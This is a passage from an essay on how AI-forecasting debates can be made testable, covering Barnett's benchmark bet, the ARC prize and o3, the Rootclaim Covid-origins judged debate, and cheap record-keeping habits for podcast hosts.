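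Within months, a new model scored far higher on MATH than any earlier model. Barnett then downloaded the problems, apparently for the first time, and found that many needed only a formula and some arithmetic. The previous best score, 6.9%, had come from a version of GPT-2, a small and already old model. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning the 2026 bet to about 50%. He conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu conceded that December, more than two years before the earlier deadline.

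In a retrospective, Barnett found fault with nearly all his milestones, though he still thought he had been right about the one involving dishes. He noted that random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, that incorrect programs could pass the APPS tests, and that most people drive well over 100,000 miles in their lives.

The bet succeeded in that the losers admitted defeat without arguing about the rules, but it was much less successful at testing timelines. One reader told Barnett that losing so early should persuade him of the three-to-seven-year view. He disagreed, because doing well on tests and transforming the world are different events. Over two years, his median for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI that radically transforms human life from about 2070 to 2047. The second change was large but still left him decades away from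 the view he had bet against. In 2025 Besiroglu still told Patel that the full automation of remote work was about 15 years away.

Anyone copying the bet should look at the test before choosing the threshold. Each side should also write down in advance how much a loss would change its predicted date for AGI, as Christiano did for the Olympiad.

### A million-dollar test

In June 2024, Patel's interview with François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, accompanied the announcement of a prize fund of more than $1 million. Chollet argued that language models mostly reuse patterns from their training data and cope badly with anything new. He had designed a test called ARC to measure how well a system copes with new problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. Most are easy for people. He and Mike Knoop,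 a software entrepreneur, offered the main prize for a program that scored at least 85%.

That December, OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% with a huge amount of computing power and about 76% with much less. o3 did not win the prize because the contest limited computing power and barred internet access. Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough but said o3 wasn't AGI, since it still failed some very easy puzzles.

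The score didn't settle who had been right in the interview. An optimist could say that a system built on a language model had done what Chollet's critique suggested such models couldn't. Chollet could say that o3 was a different kind of system from the ones he had criticised, because it searched through many lines of reasoning before answering. His team has since released two harder versions of ARC, and high scores on those haven't ended the argument either.

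The prize rules defined a winning score precisely but did not specify what that score would imply about AGI. Patel or another host could address this by asking, before anyone reaches the score, "If a model passes this next year, what will you say then?"

### Two judges and $200,000

People can appoint judges for questions that no test or date will settle. Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, runs Rootclaim, a project that estimates the probability of disputed claims by assigning a number to each piece of evidence. He offers to bet $100,000 on its conclusions, and both sides must deposit the money before the debate begins.

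One of its conclusions was that Covid-19 had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. Peter Miller, a programmer with no debating experience, bet that it had come from animals. As Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* describes, the two men jointly chose a microbiologist and an applied mathematician as judges and paid them $5,000 each for about 100 hours of work. In each of three sessions, both sides spoke for 90 minutes and then took questions. They shared their slides ten days before each session and answered written questions two days before, so they had much longer to find a rebuttal than a podcast guest does.

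Both judges decided for Miller, and listeners moved towards his side too. A prediction market on the result began at 70% for the laboratory side and swung towards Miller as the videos came out. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, went from about 50% to 90% for an animal origin. Another listener who wrote about the debate went from 65–80% for a laboratory leak to below 10%. These listeners chose to follow more than 15 hours of argument about viruses, so a typical audience might respond differently. A group of superforecasters also favoured an animal origin by 75% to 25% at about that time, but the debate was one of ten sources they had found especially interesting, so their opinion was not fully independent.

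The verdicts did not persuade Wilf. He thought Miller's skill as a debater might have counted for more than the evidence, and he objected to how the judges handled numbers. Miller had claimed that a pandemic starting with a laboratory leak would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of first appearing at the animal market where doctors found the earliest known cases. Wilf's strongest evidence was a feature of the virus that helps it infect human cells. He said he could have put the chance that this feature evolved naturally at one in a million, but he used 1 in 20 to allow for mistakes in his reasoning.

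If a judge combined those two figures, the evidence would favour an animal origin by 500 to 1 (10,000 ÷ 20). With Wilf's unadjusted figure, it would favour a leak by 100 to 1 (1,000,000 ÷ 10,000). Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, complained that when the judges could not decide between the sides, they ended up with "some average of the two", and that this rewarded whoever had given the more extreme numbers.

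His point about the numbers is good, but it may not explain why he lost. Both judges said their calculations only supplemented their general assessment of the evidence, and one wrote 30,000 words about that evidence. Miller had also shown a slide that multiplied the probabilities of about 20 unlikely steps to get an absurdly small number. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, he meant it entirely as a joke at Rootclaim's expense. Wilf wrote another reply after the verdicts, and the two sides still disagree.

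A judged debate about AGI would run into the same difficulty if one guest gave a model's estimate and the other gave an estimate already adjusted for the chance that the model was wrong. A host can avoid this by asking each guest for both numbers. Judges could also start with questions that will be settled within a year. If they kept choosing the wrong side, listeners would know to ignore their verdict on claims about 2040.

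### Cheaper habits

Most hosts can't raise $200,000 or recruit a microbiologist, but they can keep better records. Four habits would take little money or effort, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

Guests can each write down a few probabilities before the conversation and again at the end. The Forecasting Research Institute did this and found that its sceptics hardly changed their estimates. Recording probabilities lets listeners measure a change of mind, but there is little reason to think it makes anyone more accurate.

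Recorded odds also help listeners judge how much a result should count. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* gives both bettors' estimates. Remmelt, who bet on a crash, thought he had roughly a 25% chance of winning, while his opponent put it at about 4%. If the conditions for a crash are met, the result favours Remmelt's estimate by about 6 to 1 (0.25 ÷ 0.04). If not, it favours his opponent's by only 1.3 to 1 (0.96 ÷ 0.75). The opponent added that if he lost, it would mostly be for some odd reason, such as fraud at one of the companies, so listeners would know to discount that kind of loss.

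People can misunderstand each other even when they offer to bet, if nobody has recorded their odds. Samo Burja, a guest on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, said he would bet that AGI was 20 to 50 years away and would not arrive in the next five. A listener offered to stake $1,000 against Burja's $100 that it would, and proposed a Metaculus question to decide the result (*A bet for Samo Burja*). The listener's side of that bet would be fair only to someone at least 91% sure of AGI within five years (1,000 ÷ 1,100). The listener may have been that confident, or may just have wanted to make a small bet interesting. A host could have found out by asking each of them for a percentage.

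**Agreeing on definitions in advance** has the best evidence behind it, although that evidence comes from surveys. When AI Impacts asked researchers about occupations instead of tasks, their median date moved by 69 years, and nothing suggests that podcast guests are unaffected by such changes in wording.

The definition should specify the kind of date as well as the event. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) in November of that year, explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. A year can be the most likely one even if AGI will probably come after it. Similarly, Barnett's median for a radical transformation was 2047 while his most likely year was 2034, so he could truthfully have given either date to a host who asked when he expected it.

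After someone misrepresented his views, Alexander set them out as definitions and dated probabilities in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He forecasts separately how long it will then take before AI actually does half of those jobs, with even odds that it takes less than ten years. A statement like this takes about 20 seconds to read aloud, and it would have prevented several of the misunderstandings between Patel and his guests.

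Someone other than the host can annotate the transcript, commenting on the guest's claims point by point. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) keeps his comments separate from Christiano's claims and uses quotation marks only for exact words. A reader can see that Christiano's estimate of about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year assumes that companies don't slow down. Christiano put the risk of losing control during that year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed.

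An annotator can preserve conditions like these, which titles and summaries often omit. But Mowshowitz also leaves some points out and has strong opinions of his own. There seems to be no experiment on whether reading annotations helps people judge the experts better.

The evidence for bringing a guest back comes from individual cases. Amodei clarified his forecast about code because Patel asked about it after the deadline. Forecasters can also check their claims without a host, as Todd did when he went back to an article he had written in March 2025. He found that he had been right about what would keep driving progress, but that his figures for the end of 2026 were too low. He also scored other people's forecasts and found that AI company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. A listener would have done well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18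 months. That correction rests on only 18 months of unusually fast progress, but nobody could have worked it out if the leaders had not given dates.

A return visit is less useful if guests grade their own predictions. Christiano said in November that he was generally very happy with many of his past predictions about AI. Mowshowitz thought that even the people who had expected fast progress had expected too little. A listener needs Christiano's original numbers to judge who is right, and the host is the obvious person to bring them. Patel could book Erdil now for January 2028 and send him the wording of the Steam question before any of the 30 games exist.
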